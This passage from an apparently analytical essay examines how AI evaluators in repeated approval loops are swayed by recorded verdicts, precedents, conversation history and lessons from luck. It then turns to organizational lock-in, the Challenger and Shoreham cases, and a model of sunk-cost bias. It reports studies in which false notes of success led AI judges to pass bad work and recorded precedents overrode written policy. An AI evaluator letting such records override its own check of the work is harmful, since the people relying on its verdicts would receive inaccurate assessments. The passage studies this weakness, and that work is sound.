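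A record written by earlier AI evaluators probably has less influence than an expert's note. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 lists of possible errors, then showed it notes alleging errors it hadn't marked. It went on to mark 80% of these errors when the note came from a domain expert, 62% when the note was unattributed, 54% when it came from an automated checker, and 38% when it came from an earlier AI judge.

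Wording mattered too. Sonnet marked 62% when notes from the automated checker said "definitely" and 22% when they said "possibly". Notes from an expert had a larger effect when they stated that the errors were present than when they asked the judge to verify them. If approvals work in the same way, a file that calls A "definitely the right direction" will sway the next evaluator more than one that calls it promising and asks for another look at battery life. This is an inference, because all of these notes alleged errors.

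The main experiment tested the effect of approval directly, since half of its comparison used false claims that the work had succeeded. On four of the five sets of tasks, these claims overturned between 5% and 34% of correct failing verdicts, while false claims of failure overturned between 28% and 61% of correct passing ones. On the fifth, software repairs, false claims of success overturned more verdicts, 36% against 21%. Brown and colleagues suspect that the judges may have known this widely used benchmark from their training, and that passing tests made false claims of failure less convincing. A recorded approval can therefore make an AI judge pass bad work even when the judge is able to check it, though a recorded rejection usually has a larger effect.

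### Past cases that resemble the new one

Yao and colleagues studied something closer to precedent. They had a model decide a customer's request under a company's written policy, showed it three past cases, and varied the decisions recorded for those cases. One customer had bought a computer game nine days earlier, played it for three hours, and wanted a refund because an update had removed an advertised feature. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played less than two hours and left other requests to the company's discretion.

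The three past cases were copies of the new request with a few details changed. When the file recorded them as denied, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the new request in none of six tries. When the file recorded them as approved, the model approved the request in all six tries, citing the similar past cases as a reason.

Yao and colleagues chose requests that were close calls, which DeepSeek approved in some tries and denied in others. Across 65 such requests under nine paraphrased public policies, changing the recorded earlier decisions from deny to approve raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Under six invented policies, the rate rose by 54 points for DeepSeek and by 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

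The researchers also varied the facts of the past cases. Some sets of near-copies deserved approval under the policy, such as customers who had played for less than two hours, while others deserved denial. DeepSeek's approval rates under the public policies were:

| Recorded decision | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
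| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

With no past cases at all, the rate was 55.1%.

The middle row, in which past cases carried no decision, separates the effect of recorded approvals from that of recorded denials. Compared with that row, approvals raised the rate by 11 points in one column and 14 in the other, an average of 13, while denials lowered it by an average of 29. Denials therefore account for more than two thirds of the 42-point effect, and attributing all of it to earlier approvals would exaggerate their effect about threefold.

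The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect from the decisions. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek approved a request 26 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, and Luna 21 points less often. Three hours of play may have looked like a lot next to three customers who had played for less than two. Yao and colleagues call this a contrast, and it could be a sensible way to notice what a request lacks.

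However, it didn't consistently improve the decisions, because it led the model away from the human answer about as strongly as toward it. Three people judged 40 of the requests, and the contrast was about as large on requests they would have approved (25 points) as on those they would have denied (23 points).

Recorded decisions swayed DeepSeek much more when they concerned near-copies of the request it was evaluating. Changing those decisions moved approval by 43 points, compared with 9 points when the records showed near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The 95% interval for the smaller effect reached zero. The prompt told DeepSeek to apply the written rules to the facts, and many of the recorded decisions contradicted those rules. Its approvals nonetheless resembled following precedent, in which the most similar cases should carry the most weight.

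### From refund requests to successive plans

Successive plans for A are likely to be very similar. The eleventh probably has the same battery chemistry, equipment and staff as the tenth, with a few new measurements and a revised budget. If AI evaluators treat plans as these models treated refund requests, earlier approvals would help A's next plan much more than they would help a plan for B. As a rough illustration, if approvals raised a near-copy's chances by 13 points and an unrelated plan's by a fifth of that, or less than 3, A would have an advantage of about 10 points unrelated to its merits.

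The contrast with earlier plans could make an evaluator less likely to approve a new one. A's early plans may have been its best, because the laboratory made the easy improvements first. An eleventh plan that offers a 1% gain looks poor beside a second plan that delivered 15%, so an evaluator who sees both may reject it. In the refund data, for example, DeepSeek's approval rate was 11 points lower with correctly recorded approvals than with no past cases. The strength of the earlier cases more than cancelled the effect of their approvals.

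That comparison doesn't show negative momentum, because the facts in the file differ as well as the verdicts. The comparison closest to the test for momentum is 44.1% with recorded approvals against 33.1% with the same past cases but no decisions, which suggests momentum of 11 percentage points.

The contrast effect might not help B either. It was still 22 points when the past cases came from a different request, compared with 29 for near-copies. A file of A's strongest plans might therefore lower the evaluator's rating of B's first plan almost as much as its rating of A's eleventh. If the evaluator has to approve one plan each quarter, lowering both ratings leaves their order much the same, and A keeps the advantage it gets from earlier approvals. The effect would matter more if the evaluator could reject every plan.

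The brake also fails when A's early plans were poor and earlier evaluators approved them by mistake. The next plan then benefits both from the approvals and from comparison with weak work. In the refund study, the matching condition used past cases that deserved denial but were recorded as approved, and it produced the highest approval rate in the table, 73.6%.

Earlier rejections could favour A even if its approvals had no effect. Many of the 110 plans the laboratory turned down may have been good, since only one could win each quarter. If the files mark them all as rejected, an evaluator may assume that a plan for B was bad when it only narrowly lost. When the generator proposes nearly the same plan for B next quarter, the earlier rejection will already be on file. In the refund data, a recorded denial had about twice the effect of a recorded approval, and seven of the eight judges studied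 by Kapetanovic and colleagues scored a text lower after seeing a failing score. The research on persistent rejection is therefore relevant to how a direction stays in place, although none of these studies ran a loop in which A and B competed.

### Earlier turns in a conversation

Earlier verdicts may also influence later ones within a single cycle. To save computing time, the laboratory might have its evaluator judge all twelve proposals in one conversation, so that it can still see its first eleven answers when it reads the last proposal. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. Each question came either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly divided.

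The history changed the answers by about 5 percentage points on average. In standardised terms, the effect was roughly twice as large when the model had been very unsure of its answer as when it had always given the same one. Five earlier turns had about as much influence as fifty. If that holds for plans, an evaluator could be affected well before the twelfth plan.

The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit reports that mostly negative histories had the strongest influence, and that even balanced ones made models more likely to answer "no". But under the stated definition of the bias score, the negative scores for those two conditions would mean a shift toward "yes". In a follow-up with two small models, mostly negative histories also raised the probability of "yes". The study is therefore stronger evidence that earlier answers affect later ones than that they make a judge more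 likely to reject.

### Lessons drawn from luck

The laboratory's files may also contain lessons, short pieces of advice that a model writes after seeing how a plan turned out. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons turn a chance result into a lasting preference. In each of 256 invented settings, an agent could use either of two tools for a routine task. The better tool had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the worse one in 50–70%.

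Nakayashiki scripted a run in which the agent sensibly used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next one. The new session could read both the lesson and a log of at least 180 runs of each tool. Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool an average of 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note. The lesson added no information about the tools beyond the log and the report of the last run.

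The effect varied widely between models. Six models showed a clear effect in an exploratory analysis, with Qwen 3.8 Max choosing the worse tool 39.1% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it after the chance failure. Some of the switches may have been reasonable, because a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken unless the log included a statement that failures were independent. The effect was about 18 points without that statement and 4 points with it.

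Although bad luck made models abandon a good choice, the study found no detectable effect of good luck on whether they persisted with a bad one. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time when given the resulting lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. This may be because the log contained evidence against the worse tool from hundreds of runs. The battery laboratory has ten quarters of results on A and none on B, so a lucky start for A could have more influence there, but this is a guess.

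A chance failure could also end A's run of approvals, but it would probably do more harm to B. Evaluators can weigh one bad quarter for A against nine others. If B fails its only trial because a supplier sent contaminated material, a lesson advising against B's chemistry might be almost all the files contain about it. The laboratory would then discover that the advice was wrong only if a later evaluator approved B despite it.

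## How organizations lock in a direction without a biased evaluator

The battery laboratory could stay with direction A for decades even if its evaluators gave no weight to past spending or past verdicts. If each quarter of work on A makes the next quarter of A more productive, an evaluator who compares the plans correctly will keep approving A. This may still be lock-in, where an organization keeps choosing one direction although a different early choice would have led to a better result. Economists explained how this can happen in markets, and management researchers later applied the idea to single organizations.

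### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur published the standard model as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after setting it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology pays them more at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. In a simple version of the model, the payoffs are:

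payoff from A = a + r · n_A

payoff from B = b + r · n_B

Here a and b are an adopter's payoffs from technologies A and B if nobody else has adopted them, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of each, and r is the amount each earlier adopter adds to the payoff, for example because use reveals faults that the makers then fix. The adopters are rational and know exactly what payoff each technology would give them.

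Suppose that A's natural supporters start with a payoff of 10 from A and 5 from B, that B's supporters start with the reverse, and that each adoption adds 2. One possible run is:

| Adopter | Natural preference | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
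| 5 | B | 11 | 12 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A | 16 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A | 18 | 9 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B | 15 | 14 | A | 4 |

The eighth adopter prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of three now outweighs that preference. Every later adopter will choose A for the same reason, and each choice widens the gap. If B's supporters had happened to arrive in the places of A's supporters, B would have won just as completely. With these numbers, it takes nine adopters on average for one side to get three ahead.

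The chance that A wins depends on how large a lead each technology needs to win over the other's supporters. If A needs a lead of k_A and B needs a lead of k_B, then:

P(A wins) = k_B / (k_A + k_B)

In the example, A's chance of winning is 3/6, or 50%. If B's supporters preferred B less strongly and switched when A was only two ahead, A's chance would rise to 3/5, and B would still win 40% of the time.

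None of this happens if each adoption lowers the payoff of the next, as when builders of hydroelectric dams use up the best sites. The technology that falls behind then becomes more attractive, and the two share the market. Arthur notes that they can also share it if the gains from adoption eventually run out. This limit is important because laboratories usually learn less from the same battery eventually.

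A laboratory also differs from Arthur's adopters because it receives the benefits of every quarter itself. Suppose the first quarter of A would be worth $3 million after costs, and each quarter spent on A adds $100,000 to the value of the next. B would start at $2 million but improve by $400,000 for each quarter spent on it. An evaluator who picks the more valuable plan each quarter will always choose A, for a total of $34.5 million over ten quarters. Ten quarters of B would have brought $38 million, so the laboratory ends up $3.5 million worse off even though the evaluator correctly identified the more valuable plan each quarter.

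A more far-sighted evaluator would have counted what the laboratory would learn from its first quarters of B. At the start, B is worth more in total than A if the laboratory will use it for at least eight quarters. But after ten quarters of A, the next quarter of A is worth $4 million and the first quarter of B is still worth $2 million, so B needs at least 15 further quarters to overtake A. If the laboratory expects to close in ten quarters, even the far-sighted evaluator should now stay with A.

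A laboratory that had inherited A would make the same choice, so the test for momentum would be negative here. Removing an evaluator's bias therefore wouldn't necessarily end lock-in.

### How an organization narrows its choices

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, apply Arthur's idea to single organizations and divide the process into three phases. At first, the organization has many options, although its habits and culture already make some more likely. Then a decision sets off a self-reinforcing process, and the range of realistic options shrinks. Finally, the organization is locked in, and even newcomers reproduce the established pattern.

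The triggering decision can be large or deliberate, whereas in Arthur's model it is small and random. Sydow and colleagues also describe lock-in within organizations as a corridor that leaves room for minor variation. The battery laboratory might change A's electrolyte every year and consider itself innovative without ever testing another chemistry.

In path dependence, the direction does well for a long time, whereas escalation of commitment, as Sydow and colleagues describe it, concerns a course of action that fails from the beginning. The organization gets into trouble later, when circumstances change or something better appears and it can no longer respond. A laboratory could therefore be getting into difficulty even while its approval record is full of genuine successes.

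Sydow and colleagues name four self-reinforcing mechanisms. They had human organizations in mind, so applying these to AI approval loops is an inference.

Complementarity means that things are worth more together than apart. The battery laboratory buys a furnace for A, then test equipment that fits cells from the furnace, then software that reads the test results. Each purchase makes the next plan for A cheaper relative to a plan for B. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow et al., 2020) describes a case study by Blagoev and Schreyögg of an organization with extremely long working hours. Its recruiting, project pricing and meeting schedules came to depend on those hours, so shortening the working day would have meant changing all of them.

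An organization learns most about what it already does, which favours continuing it. The laboratory has ten quarters of data on A, so its forecasts for A are probably more accurate and more favourable than its forecasts for B. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) describes a model by Robin Cowan in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. The technology that wins may be worse than one that hardly anybody tried. If the laboratory forecasts that A will return between $3 million and $5 million and B between zero and $9 million, a cautious evaluator has a reason to choose A. But approving A again leaves the forecast for B as vague as before.

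Expectations matter because people tend to adopt what they think others will adopt, partly to end up on the winning side. The generator in an approval loop may produce a similar effect if its prompt includes the plans that won, because it may write more plans like them. Suppose it writes six plans for direction A and six for direction B in the first quarter, all equally promising, and an impartial evaluator approves the best one. After each verdict, the generator replaces one plan for the losing direction with another for the winner. A's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 58% after one win and 67% after two. After about 11 quarters on average, all twelve plans would be for the same direction.

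That is harmless while A and B are equally good, but not if a discovery elsewhere then makes B far better.

A rule that coordinates people becomes more useful as more of them follow it. A shared scoring sheet saves the laboratory's reviewers from arguing about standards every quarter, and plan writers learn to supply the numbers it requires. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organization's information channels and codes to long-lasting capital equipment. A scoring sheet is a good example, and it can stay in use after the reasons for writing it are gone.

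Suppose the sheet requires tests at 60°C because A works best at that temperature. B works best at room temperature and gets a low score, even if the laboratory's customers will never use the battery in the heat. An evaluator who follows this sheet carefully can still choose the wrong plan. A criterion that favors plans using the existing furnace is different because using that furnace is a real saving. Comparing two evaluators who use the same sheet would not reveal the problem, so the laboratory has to check each criterion against what it wants from a battery.

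A laboratory may become locked in even though, unlike a market, it has somebody in charge who can order a change. Sydow and colleagues report a 2019 computer simulation by Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau that tested hierarchical authority against self-reinforcing processes. Authority prevailed at first, but its influence faded and the process ended in lock-in. The result depends on how the model represents authority. Still, an order to consider B could plausibly achieve little if the equipment, data and scoring sheet all stayed as they were.

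### How often lock-in happens

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think lock-in to an inferior option is much rarer than these models suggest. They distinguish three situations that people call path dependence. In the first, early choices have lasting effects but cause no loss. In the second, early choices turn out badly because of something nobody knew at the time. In the third, people stay on a worse path even though they know, or could find out, that a better one is available and worth switching to. Only the third is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that writers often use evidence of the first two to support claims of the third.

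In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter would get a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster. If everybody's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is better once there are more than 30. Liebowitz and Margolis ask what the adopters know. If they know the payoffs and expect many adopters, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, the choice of A was unlucky but not an avoidable mistake.

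Even if the adopters know too little, someone better informed could profit by getting B started. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine A and B as two towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner who will earn higher rents as more firms arrive. With 100 firms to attract, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on incentives and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner can outbid A's despite B's worse start.

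This objection is stronger against lock-in at the battery laboratory than in most markets. The laboratory would keep B's later gains, so it has good reason to fund B through a slow start if B will be worth more in the end. But it has to know that B will improve, and nobody may ever make that forecast if the generator has stopped proposing B and the files contain only measurements of A. Liebowitz and Margolis would class the loss as the result of limited knowledge. That seems fair as a judgment of the evaluators, but the approvals of A also determined which experiments the laboratory ran, so the approval loop helped cause the lack of knowledge about B.

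Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the best-known cases of lock-in, including the claim that the VHS video format beat a superior rival, Sony's Betamax, through early luck. By their account, Betamax went on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 and outsold Betamax within months because its larger cassettes allowed longer recordings. They also reject the claim that typists are stuck with an inferior QWERTY keyboard. In a 1998 encyclopedia entry, they conclude that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but add that less is known outside markets. A laboratory's internal approvals are closer to the non-market case, since no rival product appears to show that B works.

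Sydow and colleagues regard this critique as an attempt to make path dependence look negligible, but they agree that path dependence is the exception. They would also call a path inefficient if it leaves an organization unable to respond to future changes, even if no better option exists yet. This makes lock-in easier to claim. Losing flexibility does harm an organization, but it isn't evidence that another direction would have done better.

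Researchers usually support path dependence with case histories. In *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence* (2010), Jean-Philippe Vergne and Rodolphe Durand recommend simulations, experiments and the study of counterfactuals instead. A history records only one sequence of events. A historian who saw A win in the run of Arthur's model above could describe its early lead in detail, but couldn't tell from that run alone whether A was bound to win or B would have won with a different order of arrivals.

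Sydow and colleagues had proposed a stricter standard for case histories. A researcher should identify a better alternative that the organization can't pursue, a self-reinforcing mechanism, and the event that set it off. They would reject the claim if the mechanism were missing. This standard rules out many loose accounts but doesn't supply the missing comparison. Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010), in *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, answer Vergne and Durand with a different argument. They treat lock-in as a temporary stabilization and say that people strategically manipulate self-reinforcing mechanisms. Sydow and colleagues accept that no path lasts forever, but a company can go bankrupt before its path ends.

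The missing comparison is easier to obtain for an AI approval loop than for a company, which cannot rerun its own history. A developer could run 100 copies of the loop in a simulated laboratory, forcing the first approval to be A in 50 copies and B in the other 50, then let them run for ten quarters without further intervention. If most copies kept the direction they started with, the first choice mattered. If those that started with B also got better results, the copies still working on A would be locked into an inferior direction. These findings would be only as reliable as the simulation.

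### The Space Shuttle flight reviews

NASA's Space Shuttle programme used something close to an approval loop. After each flight, engineers inspected the recovered booster rockets, and NASA considered their findings in a series of flight readiness reviews before approving the next launch. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how reviewers dealt with damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints.

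The design of the space shuttle's booster joints didn't allow for any damage to the rubber rings that sealed them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. They looked for a cause, tested the seal and judged the risk acceptable. By 1984 their analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test had shown that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. Then, on a flight in April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA made the problem a formal constraint on launches but waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On the next flight, on 28 January 1986, a booster joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

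Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules and believed the flights were safe. Each anomaly they accepted became part of the standard for judging the next. The night before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, but they had to argue against a record of earlier anomalies that they had helped to accept.

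Precedent was therefore the main influence. Relying on it wasn't entirely unreasonable, because a flight that survives erosion is some evidence that the joint tolerates it, but that evidence is weak. A joint that failed on one flight in 25 would survive ten flights in a row about two times in three. The 1985 damage also exceeded what the analysis had said was possible, which should have reduced confidence in the earlier acceptances instead of leading to another one.

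The sunk cost was the money already spent on the boosters and the rest of the programme. It may have made people reluctant to question the design, but Vaughan's explanation doesn't depend on it. The switching cost was the delay and expense of fixing the joint. After the accident, the shuttle didn't fly again for more than two and a half years. NASA made other changes in that time, so this overstates the delay from the joint alone, but a reviewer in 1985 could reasonably have expected a redesign to disrupt the schedule. The switching cost belonged in the decision, but it didn't make the joint any safer, and the reviews needed to weigh it openly against the risk to the crew.

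### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced that it would build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, for about $75 million. By the time the company gave up in 1989, the project had cost more than $5 billion, and the plant had never begun commercial operation. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw followed the whole project in *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (1993) and found that the reasons for continuing changed over time.

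The first reasons for building the Shoreham nuclear plant were economic. Demand for electricity was growing, and many utilities expected nuclear power to be cheap. As delays and costs mounted in the 1970s, managers had also publicly committed themselves to the plant, and escalation of the kind Staw had studied in the laboratory became a more plausible explanation for continuing. By the 1980s the company's survival depended on Shoreham. Local opposition had grown after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and in 1983 Suffolk County refused to help plan an evacuation, which threatened the plant's operating licence.

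So Shoreham had some biased evaluators, but bias can't explain all of the company's commitment to the plant. The billions spent on construction were a sunk cost, but who would pay for them was still undecided. If the company abandoned the plant, it might have to write off those billions without recovering them from its customers, and it might go bankrupt. This was a real switching cost for the company, even though its size depended on past spending.

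For the region as a whole, much of this cost was a transfer, because shareholders and lenders would have to pay whatever customers didn't. An evaluator working for the company and one working for the public could therefore have disagreed about Shoreham without either making an error.

Precedent seems to have had less influence than in the shuttle reviews. The company had precedents in its own earlier decisions and in other utilities, which were building nuclear plants when it started. But regulators had to approve construction and operation separately, so they could allow the company to build the plant and still refuse to let it run.

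The company finally left Shoreham under an agreement with New York State. It sold the plant to a public authority for one dollar, and the state let it recover much of its investment through higher electricity rates. The agreement removed much of the financial penalty for leaving. The company's sunk costs were at their highest by then, so if they alone had kept the project alive, that should have been the hardest time to leave.

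## How momentum adds up over cycles and whether it amounts to a goal

The company's exit from Shoreham at the peak of its sunk costs is awkward for a simple argument about approval loops, which runs as follows:

1. Evaluators see how much a direction has already received.
2. Seeing this makes them more likely to approve its next plan than the plan's merits justify.
3. Every approval adds to what the direction has received.
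4. Therefore the direction perpetuates itself.

Evaluators who read the accounts see past spending, and approving a plan adds to it. Whether past spending raises approval beyond merit is disputed, but even if it always did, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Such a bias would make a direction last longer than it should, but a direction with a 73% chance of approval at each review will still be rejected sooner or later. A direction can only last forever if its risk of rejection keeps shrinking. If its merits stay the same, the argument therefore needs the further premise that the bias keeps growing as spending does.

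### An illustrative model

A small model shows how much depends on that premise. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, not a published result, and its numbers are invented. The chance that the evaluator approves direction A is:

P(approve A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(D + k · S) / s))

D, A's forward-looking advantage, is its forward-looking value minus direction B's. S is the amount spent on A so far, and k is the weight the evaluator gives to that amount. The noise, s, is how much verdicts on the same plan vary from one evaluator or run to the next. When D + kS is zero, the probability of approval is one half. As D + kS rises above zero, that probability approaches one.

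In the battery laboratory's eleventh quarter, with amounts in millions of dollars, S is 20. The next quarter of A is worth $1 million and the next quarter of B $2 million, so D is −1. Suppose s is 1 and k is 0.1, which means the evaluator treats every $1 million already spent as another $100,000 of future benefit. An unbiased evaluator, with k at zero, would approve A 27% of the time. The biased one sees A as $1 million better than B instead of $1 million worse and approves it 73% of the time, so the momentum is 46 percentage points.

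Each approval adds $2 million to S, so A's chance rises to 77%, 80%, 83% and 86% at the next four reviews. Multiplied together, the five chances give A a 32% chance of passing all five reviews. With an unbiased evaluator, it would be 0.14%.

Now suppose that the bias starts at the same level but never grows, perhaps because the evaluator notices that A has a long history without caring exactly how long. A's chance stays at 73%, and it survives five reviews with a chance of 0.21. The difference looks modest, but it becomes much larger over time:

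| Reviews survived in a row | No bias | Bias stays at $2 million | Bias grows with spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14% | 20.9% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 4.4% | 20.5% |
| 20 | practically zero | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Every review, forever | 0 | 0 | 15.7% |

With a constant bias, A faces the same 27% risk of rejection every quarter, so the laboratory is certain to abandon it eventually. With a growing bias, each approval cuts the odds of rejection by about 18%. The risk shrinks so quickly that A has about a 16% chance of never being abandoned, even though B is better throughout. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in an experiment with only one or two decisions, since A's chance of approval at the second review is 73% with a constant bias and 77% with a growing one.

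Few directions keep the same merits for that long, so suppose D falls by d every cycle. The bias grows by k times the new spending, here 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000 a quarter. If A's advantage worsens by $100,000 a quarter, its chance of never being abandoned drops from 16% to about 3%. If it worsens by $200,000 or more, that chance is zero. In general, a direction can continue forever only if k times the new spending exceeds d.

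The bias also has to grow fast enough. People often respond to proportions, so a second $20 million might affect an evaluator less than the first did. Suppose the bias is again worth $2 million today but grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of spending adds about $450,000. A's chance of surviving five reviews is then 24%. Although the bias never stops growing, the risk of rejection shrinks so slowly that the laboratory is certain to abandon A eventually.

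So far, a single rejection has ended A permanently. A real loop might switch to B for one quarter and then return to A. With a constant bias, the evaluator would keep choosing A in 73% of quarters, compared with 27% for an unbiased evaluator. Each quarter spent on A instead of B loses $1 million, so the bias would cost about $460,000 a quarter on average, even though neither choice would be permanent.

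A growing bias has a larger effect in this version if spending on B counts in B's favour at the same rate, so that the evaluator responds to the difference between the two totals. With $20 million spent on A and nothing on B, as today, there is about a 99% chance that A wins every quarter from some point on. If the laboratory had started with nothing spent on either, that chance would have been about 1%, so ten early approvals would be enough to reverse the likely outcome. This extreme result again depends on the bias growing in proportion to the money, without limit.

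### Whether the bias keeps growing

In Howard Garland's 1990 experiment, which used a story like the one about the plane invisible to radar, people became more willing to put in further money as the share of the budget already spent rose. This suggests a bias that grows over cycles, but only up to a limit, because the share can't exceed 100%. Once the bias reaches that limit, the model behaves as it does with a constant bias.

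Even the growth below the ceiling may come from how close the project is to completion, not how much money has been spent. Boehne and Paese (2000) describe five experiments by Conlon and Garland in which the degree of completion mattered and the amount already spent had virtually no effect. The battery programme has no agreed end point, so there is no total against which to measure progress. An evaluator might use the annual budget instead, but the share spent would then climb to 100% every December and start again in January. If every plan described A as nearly finished, the bias would be strong but wouldn't grow.

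Spending can also turn people against a project. Heath (1995) proposes that people set a mental budget for a project, count spending against it and stop when it runs out. They may set the budget equal to the total return they expect, which is the break-even point. Fennema (2007) explains that Heath found students sometimes stopped investing even though the future benefits exceeded the future costs.

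Suppose the evaluators expect A to return $24 million when it is finished, and treat that as their spending limit. They will reach it in two quarters. If A then needs one last payment of $2 million, they will refuse, although paying would bring in $24 million and stopping would bring in nothing. In the model, past spending would count for A up to the limit and against A afterwards, so A could win at most two more reviews, however strong the bias had been before.

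Heath expects escalation mainly where people have set no budget or find spending hard to track. An approval loop could easily create those conditions. Each plan for A stays within its own $2 million budget, so an evaluator who checks every plan against its budget never sees A approach a spending limit. Drexler regards time and budget constraints on each task as a safeguard against AI systems that seek power. These constraints end the task, but work in the same direction can continue under next quarter's budget.

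Experiments with several rounds of investment don't generally show a bias that keeps growing. Heath reports that McCain (1986) argued that escalation happens only early in a project, while people are still working out what the first failures mean. When McCain ran Staw's task over multiple rounds, people invested more after the first bad news but less later. Staw and Fox had found a similar reversal in an earlier experiment. These results don't prove that past spending had less influence in later rounds, because each round also brought more evidence of failure. In the model's terms, k could have stayed the same while D fell.

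The same problem of interpretation arises with oil wells. In *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which between one and four wells had already come up dry. The geologists became less likely to invest as the sunk costs mounted. Each dry well lost money, but it was also evidence about whether there was any oil, and that evidence evidently mattered more to them. Evaluators in an approval loop may respond similarly if the results are that easy to read. Ten quarters of ambiguous battery measurements make it easier for an evaluator to stay hopeful.

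Past spending may even have the opposite effect when the money is real. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), participants made an initial investment and then decided whether to add a second. The larger the first investment, the less likely they were to continue. The paper seems to be the final version of the 2020 study that Białek and colleagues cited, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. In the model, this effect would make k negative, and a long history would make A easier to stop.

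The best evidence for a growing bias comes from Swoopo, an online penny auction site. Each bid typically cost a nonrefundable $0.75 and made the bidder the leader. The leader won if nobody else bid before a timer ran out, and each new bid added time. A bidder could therefore face the same decision dozens of times as their losses accumulated. Augenblick (2015) studied about 166,000 of these auctions in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*.

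The auctions can separate a constant bias from a growing one. Someone who enjoys winning or taking risks should overbid by about as much at the end as at the start, while someone swayed by sunk costs should bid sensibly at first and overbid more as the auction goes on. In the formats that made up 93% of the auctions, early bids were close to break-even. When an auction lasted long enough, people were still paying 75 cents for bids that returned only 18 to 24 cents on average.

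That pattern alone could arise because the keenest bidders stay longest. Augenblick therefore also followed the same people across different auctions and found that they became less likely to leave as their own spending in an auction rose. Raising that spending by a given percentage had 50% to 95% as much effect as raising the value of the prize by the same percentage. Money lost in other recent auctions made very little difference, so the bias seems specific to one undertaking, much as momentum is specific to one direction. The effect fell to nearly zero among the most experienced bidders. *Learning through simultaneous play* (Gonçalves and Fonseca, 2016) also found that bidders in penny auctions were less likely to drop out the more bids they had placed.

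These results support the missing premise, but only over minutes or hours and with people spending their own money. They also don't establish how fast the bias grows. Augenblick's theory adds a constant amount of perceived value for every dollar spent, as k does, but his regressions use the logarithm of spending. In the illustrative model, that difference can determine whether A has any chance of lasting forever.

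When approvals are quarterly, the influence of past spending also has time to fade between them, as it seemed to among Arkes and Blumer's theatregoers. If an evaluator gives the latest quarter's $2 million full weight, the quarter before it half, the one before that a quarter, and so on, the weighted total never goes above $4 million, however long A runs. With k at 0.1, the bias would be worth at most $400,000, and the evaluator would approve A about 35% of the time, compared with 27% without any bias.

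For AI evaluators, the evidence that the bias grows is weaker still. When Barkett and colleagues tested o4-mini, past funding seemed to count slightly against a failing division. Two wasted searches were enough to sway Qwen3-Next, and five earlier answers swayed Temkit's models about as much as fifty. This looks more like a bias that appears early and then levels off. That pattern also fits more of the evidence on people, with the auctions as the main exception. Overall, momentum probably prolongs a direction and does some harm without making the direction permanent. Where a direction does become permanent, a more likely cause is that its benefits grow with use.

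A developer could easily see growing momentum in a real approval record when there is none. Suppose half of a company's directions are good and have a 90% chance of approval at every review, the rest have a 50% chance, and reviewers give no weight to past approvals. The company approves 70% of plans at the first review. Among directions that have survived five reviews, about 95% are good, and the company approves 88% of their next plans. The approval rate has risen only because weaker directions have dropped out. Before treating a rising approval rate as momentum, the developer would have to follow the same direction over time and allow for changes in its merits.

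### Bratman's three roles of an intention

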